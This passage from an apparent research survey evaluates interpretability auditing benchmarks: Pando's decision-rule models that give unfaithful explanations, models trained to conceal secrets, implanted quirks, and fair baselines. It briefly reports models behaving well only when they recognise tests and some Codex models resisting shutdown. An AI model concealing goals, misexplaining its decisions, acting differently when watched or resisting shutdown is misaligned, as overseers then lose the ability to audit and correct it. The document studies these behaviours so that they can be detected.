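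As with the implanted trojans, failure is strong evidence against a tool, because auditors would have less help in a real audit. Success is weaker evidence, because these models learned concealment through brief training against known kinds of questioning. Prefilling overcame that concealment for two of Cywiński's three secrets, but a model with more general concealment might resist it. White-box tools could then become more valuable, though they would need to be tested on such a model to see whether they still worked.

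### Verdict on the five criteria

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met | The researchers choose the secret before the investigation starts, although the answer key can omit side effects of the training. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Partly met | Nobody can label examples of an unknown behaviour, but prompting or a search of the training data often finds it. The criterion is met only if the behaviour survives both. |
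| Safety relevance | Partly met | The target use is finding goals that a model conceals. A technique that makes a model recite documents about its own behaviour can pass and would fail on a goal that no document describes, so the verdict holds only for secrets taught in other ways. |
| Realism | Partly met | AuditBench uses a large chat model and varied behaviours, but the results carry over only if concealment that arises without deliberate training resembles the planted kind. |
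| Sensitivity to understanding | Partly met | Naming the objective behind several odd habits requires a correct account of what drives them. Naming a secret word does not, so the criterion is met only for hidden objectives. |

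## Predicting a model's decisions when its explanations cannot be trusted

An investigator who correctly names a model's secret may have learned it by prompting alone, as often happened in the tests of hidden behaviours. A prediction task makes it easier to control for this. The investigator sees a few of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicts what the model will do on new inputs. Each prediction can be checked against the model's actual decision, so nobody has to grade a written report. The task stands in for auditing a model whose own account of its decisions is missing, incomplete or false.

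### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor with a white-box tool predicts a model's decisions more accurately than an auditor who has seen only a few past decisions. The tool may have revealed something about the model's computation, or only what the second auditor could have learned by asking the model for its reasons.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. They argue that AuditBench is vulnerable to it because its designers neither controlled how well the models explain themselves nor limited the number of prompts.

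### Planted rules and three kinds of explanation

Pando is a benchmark of 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions. Some decide whether to buy a car, some whether to watch a film, and some whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. Five are numeric and five are binary.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth 1 checks one field, for example whether the car is used. A tree of depth 4 depends on four fields and has 16 endings. Because the rules are random, general knowledge about cars doesn't help in guessing them. The researchers kept only models that made the correct decision on more than 95% of validation inputs.

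The training also determined how the models explain themselves:

- *Faithful* models give the conditions that really produced the decision.
- *No-explanation* models learned only to answer yes or no.
- *Unfaithful* models decide by one rule but explain the decision by another, which uses none of the same fields.

There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and kind of explanation.

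The investigator is a fixed two-stage agent. GPT-5.1 reads ten randomly chosen inputs, the model's decisions on them and the output of at most one tool, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. Only the tool output differs between comparisons. To get explanations by prompting, the researchers prefill the model's answer with its decision and the word "because", then let the model write ten more tokens.

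Two of the white-box tools are based on gradients. Let Δ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and let eₜ be the list of numbers that represents token t of the input. The ordinary gradient method scores a field by

score(field) = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

where the sum runs over the field's tokens. A high score means that a small change in how the model receives the field would shift the decision a lot. Relevance patching (RelP) uses modified rules for tracing importance back through the network. Another tool, circuit tracing, maps how internal features influence one another between the input and the answer.

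### Accuracy with each tool

The table shows average accuracy on the new inputs. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and prefilled explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
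| Decisions and ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Decisions and tokens similar to the activations | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree search on the ten decisions, without a language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Prefilling did best on the faithful models, even though ten tokens are probably too few to state several conditions. On the unfaithful models, prefilling made the agent slightly worse. When explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient methods added 2.6 to 4.7 points, which Zhong and colleagues summarise as 3 to 5. No other white-box tool added more than half a point in any condition.

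Without explanations, RelP raised accuracy more at tree depth 2 (from 83.9% to 90.4%) than at depth 4 (from 57.2% to 60.8%). Ten decisions cannot cover the 16 endings of a depth 4 tree, so an agent that knows all four fields still can't work out the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored whether the agent named the right fields, using F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the agent named. At depth 4, RelP raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%.

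The tree search baseline generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses neither the model's internals nor its explanations, yet it came within 0.2 points of RelP on the unfaithful models and beat ordinary gradients in two of the three conditions. Much of the gain from gradients may therefore come from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten decisions.

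Zhong and colleagues include the tree search only for calibration, because it assumes the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. RelP was also better at identifying fields, with an average F1 of 78.4% on the no-explanation models, versus 68.0% for the tree search. Gradients seem to provide information about the rule, but the agent used little of it to improve its predictions.

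### Why the other tools did not help

To explain the failures, Zhong and colleagues used 80 car-purchase models to examine what determined each tool's score for a field. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether that field belonged to the model's rule explained only another 2%. For RelP, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model computes its decision, while most other tools mainly reflect the content of the input.

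One model, for example, decided to buy a car if the car was used. Some of its SAE features were for car models, the BMW brand and the condition of items. Such features activate when the input mentions a topic, whether or not the topic affects the decision, so the agent could not tell which ones mattered.

This account is plausible, but the SAE scores in the analysis counted features whose written descriptions mentioned a field, so poor descriptions could have hidden a useful signal. An automated search for a better agent also found no such signal. Over about 25 hours, a coding agent tried 78 versions, rejected those based on SAE features, and ended with a version that scored only 1 to 2 points above RelP.

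Damage from the original training may also partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the released no-explanation models for car purchases had lost some of Gemma's chat ability and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from Gemma's. They retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a different method, which repaired much of the damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule.

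### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain from any tool. Let D be the observed decisions, V the explanation obtained by prompting, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the average amount by which learning W reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The best possible gain is at most the square root of half this information.

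The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more probable answer. Learning W changes the probability it assigns to "yes", and its accuracy can rise by at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits this average to at most the square root of half the information.

If a tool provides 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10, so it can add at most 10 percentage points. With 0.005 nats, the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 points. If a faithful explanation already reveals the whole rule, the tool provides no further information, so the limit is zero.

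A tool can also fall far short of its limit. Suppose the predictor assigns "yes" a probability of 70%, and the tool's output changes this to 60% or 80% with equal chances. The tool provides about 0.024 nats of information, which would allow an accuracy gain of up to 11 percentage points. The actual gain is zero, because the predictor guesses "yes" in both cases.

The limit applies to an ideal predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. On the no-explanation models, RelP improved the language-model agent's accuracy by 4.7 points, to 79.7%. But the tree search shows that at least 77.1% is possible from the decisions alone, so 79.7% is at most 2.6 points above what an ideal predictor could achieve without RelP.

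### Hullman's best-case test

A low score on a task is hard to interpret if nobody knows how high the score could have been. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers should first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the available information. If the best-case gain is small, they should not use the task to evaluate a tool.

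Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define this gain as

gain = R_X − R_∅

Here R_X is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with information about each case, and R_∅ is the expected score with only the overall frequencies. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not ordering scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a best-case gain of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. They considered this enough for explanations to have a chance of helping.

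In their framework, an explanation derived from the case and the model's prediction doesn't help an ideal decision-maker, who could extract the same information unaided. It can only help people who use the available information imperfectly. The best-case gain is therefore the same for every explanation method. Pando's tools differ because their output also depends on the model's weights, which the predictor never sees, so they can give even an ideal predictor new information.

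Black-box evidence is a better baseline for an interpretability task than overall frequencies. If a prompt can recover the answer, a white-box tool has nothing to add, even if the task has a large best-case gain in Hullman's sense. Pando's bound takes the black-box evidence into account.

Pando leaves plenty of room for improvement on models that don't explain themselves. A tool that revealed the complete rule would allow more than 95% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the tree search. The harmful-request task left almost no room for improvement because a dense probe was already near-perfect.

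### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

Pando's rules are artificial, so the results may not apply to behaviour that arises without special training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a prediction task from such behaviour. They sampled 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B to each of 4,714 prompts, most of which came from real chatbot conversations. An investigator based on Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes.

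In one case, Gemma misstated the range of values a function could return. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses the investigator had considered worth testing. They removed claims that had vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

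The predictor, a language model, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could call one tool up to five times. The researchers tested activation oracles, SAEs and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary prose. The table shows the AUC for three predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
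|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Allowing more tool calls or reading more tokens made no significant difference.

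The tools' output did influence the predictor. The output usually described both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined. When this output changed Opus's answer, Opus usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. This raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

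Defenders of these tools could reply that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which researchers used the natural-language autoencoder this way. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which guessed the published cause within three attempts in at least 60% of samples. Four cases are few, but the results suggest that thinking of the right cause is often easier than confirming it.

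### What natural behaviour adds and what it costs

White-box tools can reveal a planted secret by showing a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. They lose this advantage on natural behaviour. The causes Karvonen and colleagues studied were usually features of the conversation itself, such as a parameter's name, so their presence in the activations was unsurprising.

However, the researchers do not have a complete answer key. They know what each edit did, but they do not treat the investigator's explanation of the behaviour as ground truth. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Hullman's test therefore cannot show how much room for improvement remains. There was at least a little on two Qwen models. After training on the results of other experiments, these models predicted the effects of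 edits on their own behaviour better than Opus did on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUC.

Another drawback is that a predictor can score well using general knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, a predictor that knew only the task and the class names was right more than 70% of the time, although the classifier was wrong on half the test cases. The predictor must therefore have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. A high score alone is not evidence that an explanation was useful, so Karvonen and colleagues were right to compare each tool with a predictor that saw only the conversation.

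They also barred predictors from editing the prompt or altering activations, since this would amount to running the experiment. Anyone with access to the model could run it, so they accept that the task has no practical use in itself. They intend it as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

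The results are consistent with Pando's, because all three tools describe activations, and such tools also failed in Pando. Nobody has yet shown whether gradients would help with natural behaviour. They are promising because they estimate how the output would respond to a change in the input, which is close to what the claims are about. For the same reason, researchers would have to decide whether using them is too similar to running the experiment.

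### Verdict on the five criteria

| Criterion | Planted rules (Pando) | Natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met. The researchers chose each rule and can observe every decision. | Met. Running the edited prompt shows whether a prediction is right, although the full cause remains uncertain. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Partly met. More queries would supply more labels, so the criterion is met only if a real auditor could also observe very few decisions. | Not met. Anyone with access to the model can collect labels, and models trained on them predict about as well as Opus. |
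| Safety relevance | Partly met. The task represents auditing a model that misexplains itself. The tree search does well and would fail on rules of another form, so the verdict holds only for methods that don't assume the form of the rule. | Partly met. The target use is explaining behaviour when no experiment can check the answer. Success is relevant only if those causes resemble the ones that prompt edits reveal. |
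| Realism | Not met. The models are small, their rules use ten labelled fields, and fine-tuning damaged their general abilities. | Met. The models are real releases, most prompts come from real users, and nobody planted the behaviour. |
| Sensitivity to understanding | Partly met. Identifying the right fields requires a partly correct account of the rule, but a moderate accuracy does not. | Partly met. General knowledge earns a high score, so only an improvement over the conversation-only predictor could reflect understanding gained from a tool. |

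## Known ground truth against realism in models with implanted behaviours

Implanting a behaviour in a model is the surest way to know what an interpretability method should find. Pando provides complete ground truth, which is unavailable for Gemma's natural behaviour. However, the training used to implant a behaviour may leave traces that make it unnaturally easy to find, as happened in the narrowly trained models that Minder and colleagues studied.

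### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method matters. They gave two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, three harmless behaviours, which they call quirks:

- believing eight false facts about baking cakes
- favouring Italian dishes whenever the subject is food
- mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

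Szablewski and colleagues took the usual *post-hoc* approach of fine-tuning finished models. They used example conversations, synthetic documents, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They ran each of the three methods with and without an equal amount of ordinary data, making six variants.

The seventh method, *integrated* training, imitates how a company might create a quirk by accident. OLMo's developers have published their whole training process, including a DPO stage with 378,301 pairs of answers. The researchers altered or added pairs, amounting to less than 2.5% of the total, and reran that stage. They wanted to approximate how the original data would have looked if it had happened to favour the quirk.

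The suite contains 61 models made in these ways and 96 more made by *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Every OLMo teacher had Gemma students and vice versa, because a student that starts from the same model as its teacher can pick up traits through hidden signals in the data.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to diagnose than one that mentions them occasionally. If one training method produced a stronger quirk, a tool might score better on models trained that way for that reason alone. AuditBench also varied its training methods, but did not match the strength of the quirks across them.

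Szablewski and colleagues measured strength as the share of answers to 435 relevant prompts that showed the quirk. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the variants of each quirk had similar rates. On test prompts, nearly all variants were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. An unmodified OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers on military subjects.

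The quirks rarely appeared outside their intended subjects. On 1,000 general prompts, the models in the main results showed their quirk 0.14% of the time on average, and never more than 1%.

In the last check, which was black-box, a language model that did not know the quirk read a model's ordinary answers to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was unusual. A judge rated the guess from 1 to 5. Most models scored close to 1. OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents scored much higher, so the researchers left them out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and the students of both. The check is narrow, since an investigator who asked a few questions about wars would soon notice the submarines, but it does show that the white-box tools could not have succeeded just because unrelated answers revealed the quirk.

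Even with matching, the training methods differ in several ways at once. For the submarine quirk, the integrated OLMo run used about 385,000 examples, while the post-hoc runs in the main results used between 368 and 3,040, mostly at higher learning rates. The experiment can show that the training method as a whole matters, but not which part of it is responsible.

### How much the scores varied

The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. In the main tests, they applied every tool to the difference between the model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint without the quirk.

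The table gives the final-layer logit lens scores for the five OLMo submarine models in the main results. Each score is the average probability the lens assigned to words related to the quirk, counting only its top 100 words at each position.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed with ordinary data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
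| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the lowest-scoring model mentions submarines slightly more often. The logit lens would look excellent on a benchmark built only from the highest-scoring model and nearly useless on one built only from the lowest-scoring model.

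Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers retrained the cake models on the same data in two other orders, the scores changed little. But most tools did badly on the cake quirk, which left less room for variation, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks.

Few patterns held across the suite. The ranking of training methods by readability changed from one quirk to the next, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in ordinary data, which reliably weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. A benchmark designer therefore can't assume that a model trained on mixed data is a harder test.

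The source of the training data mattered too. The researchers retrained some submarine models on conversations written entirely by a language model, rather than conversations adapted from existing datasets. The new models showed the quirk about as often as the originals but were generally harder to interpret.

### Why integrated and distilled models were harder to read

The most consistent result was that models with integrated training had the lowest or second-lowest score for almost every combination of quirk and base model when tested with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens gave one exception, for the Italian food quirk, but at a layer where that quirk's scores did not rise above the noise.

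Distillation made the quirks even harder to identify. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students distilled from them. The rate was lower still for students of post-hoc DPO teachers, at 6.0%, compared with 10.8% for integrated models, which take far more resources to make.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easy to interpret partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student learns instead from the teacher's answers, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary way of writing. Integrated training may have a similar effect, since the altered pairs are scattered among hundreds of thousands of others. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even more entangled with everything else the model learns.

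This is plausible but untested. Students distilled from models that were only prompted to show the quirk were comparatively easy to interpret, so distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. But some of those students leaked the quirk more often or revealed it in ordinary answers, so the comparison is unclear.

A tool's low score on a model is also not evidence that the model is realistic. The way researchers made the integrated models gives some reason to think they are realistic, but distilled models are mainly useful because they are difficult. Choosing models for a benchmark because tools fail on them would bias it as much as choosing models because tools succeed.

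### Judging the finished model

A designer can also examine the finished model instead of the training recipe. Wang and colleagues propose that a model organism should meet three criteria, each measured against its base model.

| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it appears with its trigger, and how often it appears when only the trigger is removed |
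| General ability is preserved | Factual knowledge (MMLU), quality of conversation (MT-Bench) and, for a specialised model, accuracy in its field |
| Outputs and activations are natural | Whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning from the base model's, and how many words related to the behaviour appear in activation differences on unrelated text |

To score the naturalness of written reasoning, a language model reads solutions to mathematics problems and guesses which of the two models wrote each one. If d is the share of correct guesses, the score is

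naturalness = min(2(1 − d), 1)

A model scores 1 if the judge can only guess and 0 if the judge is always right. The released Pando models in the test scored 0.467, so the judge was right about 77% of the time.

Few researchers have measured these properties. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier works and found that all reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully measured general chat ability. This slightly understates the work of Szablewski and colleagues, who did check that their models' answers were coherent.

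Wang and colleagues compared training recipes by building model organisms from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with biases that a medical model might plausibly acquire. One recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, another favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients.

DPO is preferable to imitation for implanting these biases. Among models that had learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of their medical accuracy than those trained by imitation, for all three biases.

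Chat data is better left out by default, because adding it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. One cause was formatting. After training with one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The activations of these models had almost no readable trace even without chat data, so there was no problem for it to fix.

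*Merge the trained model with its base model.* This means averaging their weights W:

W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_trained

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 barely changed how often the bias appeared. As q fell further, the model's medical accuracy approached the base model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count as installed.

These criteria improve on measuring the behaviour alone, but they define "natural" as similar to the base model. A model that acquired a hidden goal through ordinary training might differ from its base model in many ways, so similarity is only a rough guide to realism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could over-optimise for these measures. The evaluation could also become circular, because the score for natural activations comes from the method that Minder and colleagues used to find hidden behaviours. If designers keep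 only the models on which that method finds nothing, they can't use those models to evaluate it.

### When failure is informative

A defender of artificial tests can argue that even if they are too easy, failure is still informative, because a tool that fails with extra help is unlikely to succeed without it. For example, several of Szablewski and colleagues' tools did badly even with a reference model.

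Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a new tool would be useful in real audits. Let u be that probability, a the share of useful tools that pass the test and b the share of useless tools that pass. If the tool fails, the probability that it is useful becomes

u(1 − a) / [u(1 − a) + (1 − u)(1 − b)]

The table applies this to two tests, with invented numbers.

| Test | Useful tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Probability of usefulness after a pass | After a failure |
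|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnaturally easy | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Easy in some ways, unnaturally hard in others | 70% | 60% | 33% | 24% |

Failure on the first test is much stronger evidence than success, as the defence claims. Neither result on the second test changes the researcher's opinion much. The defence therefore holds only if useful tools almost always pass, which requires that the training created no unnatural obstacles.

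An interpretability tool that fails on a model with an implanted behaviour might have worked if the model's general abilities had not been damaged. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens revealed more about the implanted quirk in models that had kept more of these abilities. The amount it revealed had a rank correlation of 0.76 with factual knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. In one pair of cake models with equally strong quirks, one repeated itself in ordinary conversation and the other answered normally, and the lens showed more quirk-related words in the second. Wang and colleagues had found a similar relation when they retrained Pando's models.

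The evidence is mixed, however. Among the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in those that had kept more of their chat quality. All of these results are correlations, so they don't establish that damage caused the difference.

AuditBench's concealment training, which *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses for four behaviours, may be another obstacle. It is unknown whether naturally arising concealment would interfere with a tool in the same way.

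Failure in an artificial test is therefore good evidence against a tool only when training has not damaged the model and the tool has worked on something comparable. A model instructed in its prompt to show the behaviour could serve as a control, since no training is needed to implant the behaviour. Activation oracles did very well on such models. However, the models also showed their quirks on up to 12.5% of general prompts, and the oracles may have been detecting the instruction itself.

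### Behaviour that nobody planted

Google DeepMind considers model organisms far from perfect but good enough for useful projects. It prefers those built to have one specific property over those meant to imitate a misaligned future model in general. It also describes tests that use no implanted behaviours.

One option is to study a natural behaviour and confirm it by other means. For example, Anthropic used a steering vector against test awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of existing alignment tests before researchers subtracted the vector and in about 8% afterwards, which suggests that it had behaved well because it recognised the tests. The behaviour and the model are real, but the explanation is harder to confirm because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind doubts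 that this happened but considers it important to check.

A finding confirmed in one model may not hold in others. Google DeepMind's clearer instruction stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction. Google DeepMind could not investigate why because those models are closed.

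Another option is to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has good refusal training. The model learned this knowledge from ordinary text, and its developers had commercial reasons to add the refusal training, so neither was created for the experiment. An expert can check whether an extracted answer is correct. But if the answer is wrong, either the tool may have failed or the model may never have learned the answer. Researchers could help distinguish these cases by testing whether a version of the model without refusal training answers correctly.

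Refusal also differs from concealment because the model openly declines to answer and the investigator already knows what to ask for. The task is therefore a realistic test of whether a tool can extract known kinds of information, but a poor test of whether it can find a goal that nobody suspects. Researchers still need planted behaviours to test the latter, and can use natural behaviours to check whether a tool's success extends beyond planted ones.

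### What a test-builder should report

Anyone who publishes a test based on planted behaviours should report:

- how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, in every variant and in the unmodified model
- how the model's knowledge, conversation and written reasoning compare with those of its base model
- what an investigator can learn from the model's answers alone
- whether activations on unrelated text reveal the behaviour, according to a method other than the one under test
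- separate scores for several training methods and at least two base models, including integrated or distilled versions where possible
- the score that the tool gets on models without the behaviour, so that readers can recognise noise
- whether the tool needed a reference model
- for every failure, whether the same tool succeeded on a comparable behaviour in an undamaged model.

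## Choosing fair baselines

Even on a well-made model organism, a method's score means little until researchers know what other methods can achieve. The results of SHIFT and Anthropic's auditing game both became weaker evidence for interpretability after someone tried a better baseline, which was word deletion for SHIFT and semantic search for the auditing game.

### Three kinds of contest

Marks distinguishes three kinds of contest between an interpretability method and its rivals.

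In a *fair fight*, every method is subject to the task's stated restrictions. Suppose a researcher uses a model's activations and some data about honesty to make the model more honest. Marks would compare this with instructing the model to be honest, putting examples from the data in its prompt, and fine-tuning it on the data. If the researcher's method wins, that suggests the insight behind it is real, because the other methods could use the same materials and performed worse. It doesn't show that a developer should use the method, since developers can ignore the restrictions.

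In a *no-holds-barred* comparison, baselines may use any means to achieve the goal, including collecting data that the task's rules exclude. A win shows that the method is the best known way to solve the problem. SHIFT would lose such a comparison to a classifier trained on synthetic biographies.

An interpretability method is used *in the wild* when it solves a problem that somebody already has. For example, according to Google DeepMind, Anthropic could no longer properly evaluate a frontier model for alignment until interpretability researchers fixed this with a steering vector against test awareness. Such a success shows that the problem exists and that the method works under real conditions. It is weaker evidence about how the method compares with alternatives, because people who have solved an urgent problem have little reason to keep testing other solutions.

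Marks asks researchers for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two contests also depend on whether the problem is likely to occur, and he thinks researchers can partly settle that by argument. His preference makes sense for checking insights if the restrictions are reasonable.

### When a restriction is legitimate

Any restriction on baselines, including a ban on supervised learning, should reflect a shortage that would exist in the target use. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's SAE results, a commenter doubted that data would often be scarce in practice, because a developer who can afford a lot of interpretability work can also afford to create a lot of data.

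This objection suggests comparing the work SHIFT required with the work of obtaining the banned data. SHIFT needed SAEs throughout the model and hours of human reading, while a language model could easily write biographies of female professors. The difficulty of obtaining such data therefore doesn't justify the ban, although the ban was still useful for testing SHIFT.

Marks gives a better example, a model that may be telling people either what it believes or what they already think is correct. On the hardest subjects, developers may have no way to get data that distinguish the two. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from such cases, and only about 35% from discovering problems that nobody anticipated.

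Cywiński and colleagues chose an investigator that could not decode Base64, but this limit does not imitate any such shortage. Researchers should also set the rules before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a reason to exclude a baseline that has just won.

### Matching the conditions

Within the restrictions, all methods should have the same data. A method can use labels in less obvious ways than training, for example when a researcher uses them to choose an SAE latent or the strength of an intervention. If one method uses labels like this, the others should have them too.

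Model access is harder to equalise, because access to activations is often what is being tested. Comparing the method with a black-box baseline shows whether that access was necessary. Adding another white-box baseline, such as a probe, shows whether the task needed this particular method or could be done with a different tool that also uses activations.

The interpretability method and the baseline should also get the same number of queries and the same computing power. If that isn't possible, the baseline should get more, as in Minder and colleagues' test of activation differences. The resources needed to build a tool count too if a developer would have to build it.

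Researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals. When they report that a tool failed, they may instead have tuned that tool too little. In its study of whether tools help to predict the effects of edited prompts, Anthropic chose three tools that had each helped in earlier auditing games and varied their settings, so the tools' failure is more informative. In either case, researchers should choose settings on different data from those used for the final score. Kantamneni and colleagues' toolkit test applied the same rule to choosing between methods.

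Finally, researchers should compare the method with the strongest existing baseline, even if its inventors don't know of it. Nobody can prove they have found the strongest one, but a researcher can ask a sceptical colleague to look for it before publication. The baseline might not use model internals at all, like the language model that matched an SAE at model diffing by reading the models' answers.

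In commenting on the word-deletion baseline, Marks points out that a method can work as intended even if another method beats it. SHIFT could have failed if removing features had left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it. The experiment showed that this did not happen, and word deletion doesn't change that finding.

### Whether a probe is a baseline

When an interpretability method loses a comparison, the meaning of the result depends on whether researchers count the winner as an interpretability method too. Marks treats a probe used only as a classifier as a non-interpretability baseline. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, includes probes among its interpretability methods.

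A dense probe outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at detecting harmful requests. Under Marks's definition, probes are ordinary machine learning, so this result is a reason to expect less from interpretability as a whole. If probes instead count as interpretability, the result counts only against SAEs.

Marks applied his definition case by case. When researchers found a spurious cue by examining what a probe responded to, he considered the probe arguably an interpretability technique, so most of the credit that SAEs lost went to another part of interpretability. But he treated the success of semantic search almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability.

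The same trained probe can be a baseline in one experiment and an interpretability method in another, depending on whether anyone used it to understand the model. A researcher who claims that understanding the model helped needs to compare against at least one baseline that involves no such understanding. A probe used only as a classifier is a good choice.

### AxBench

AxBench shows how much work a careful comparison takes. Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents with automatically written descriptions. The SAE therefore always had a latent that supposedly represented the concept.

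For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma's ordinary answers supplied 72 negative examples. The detection test also contained misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

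score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0.

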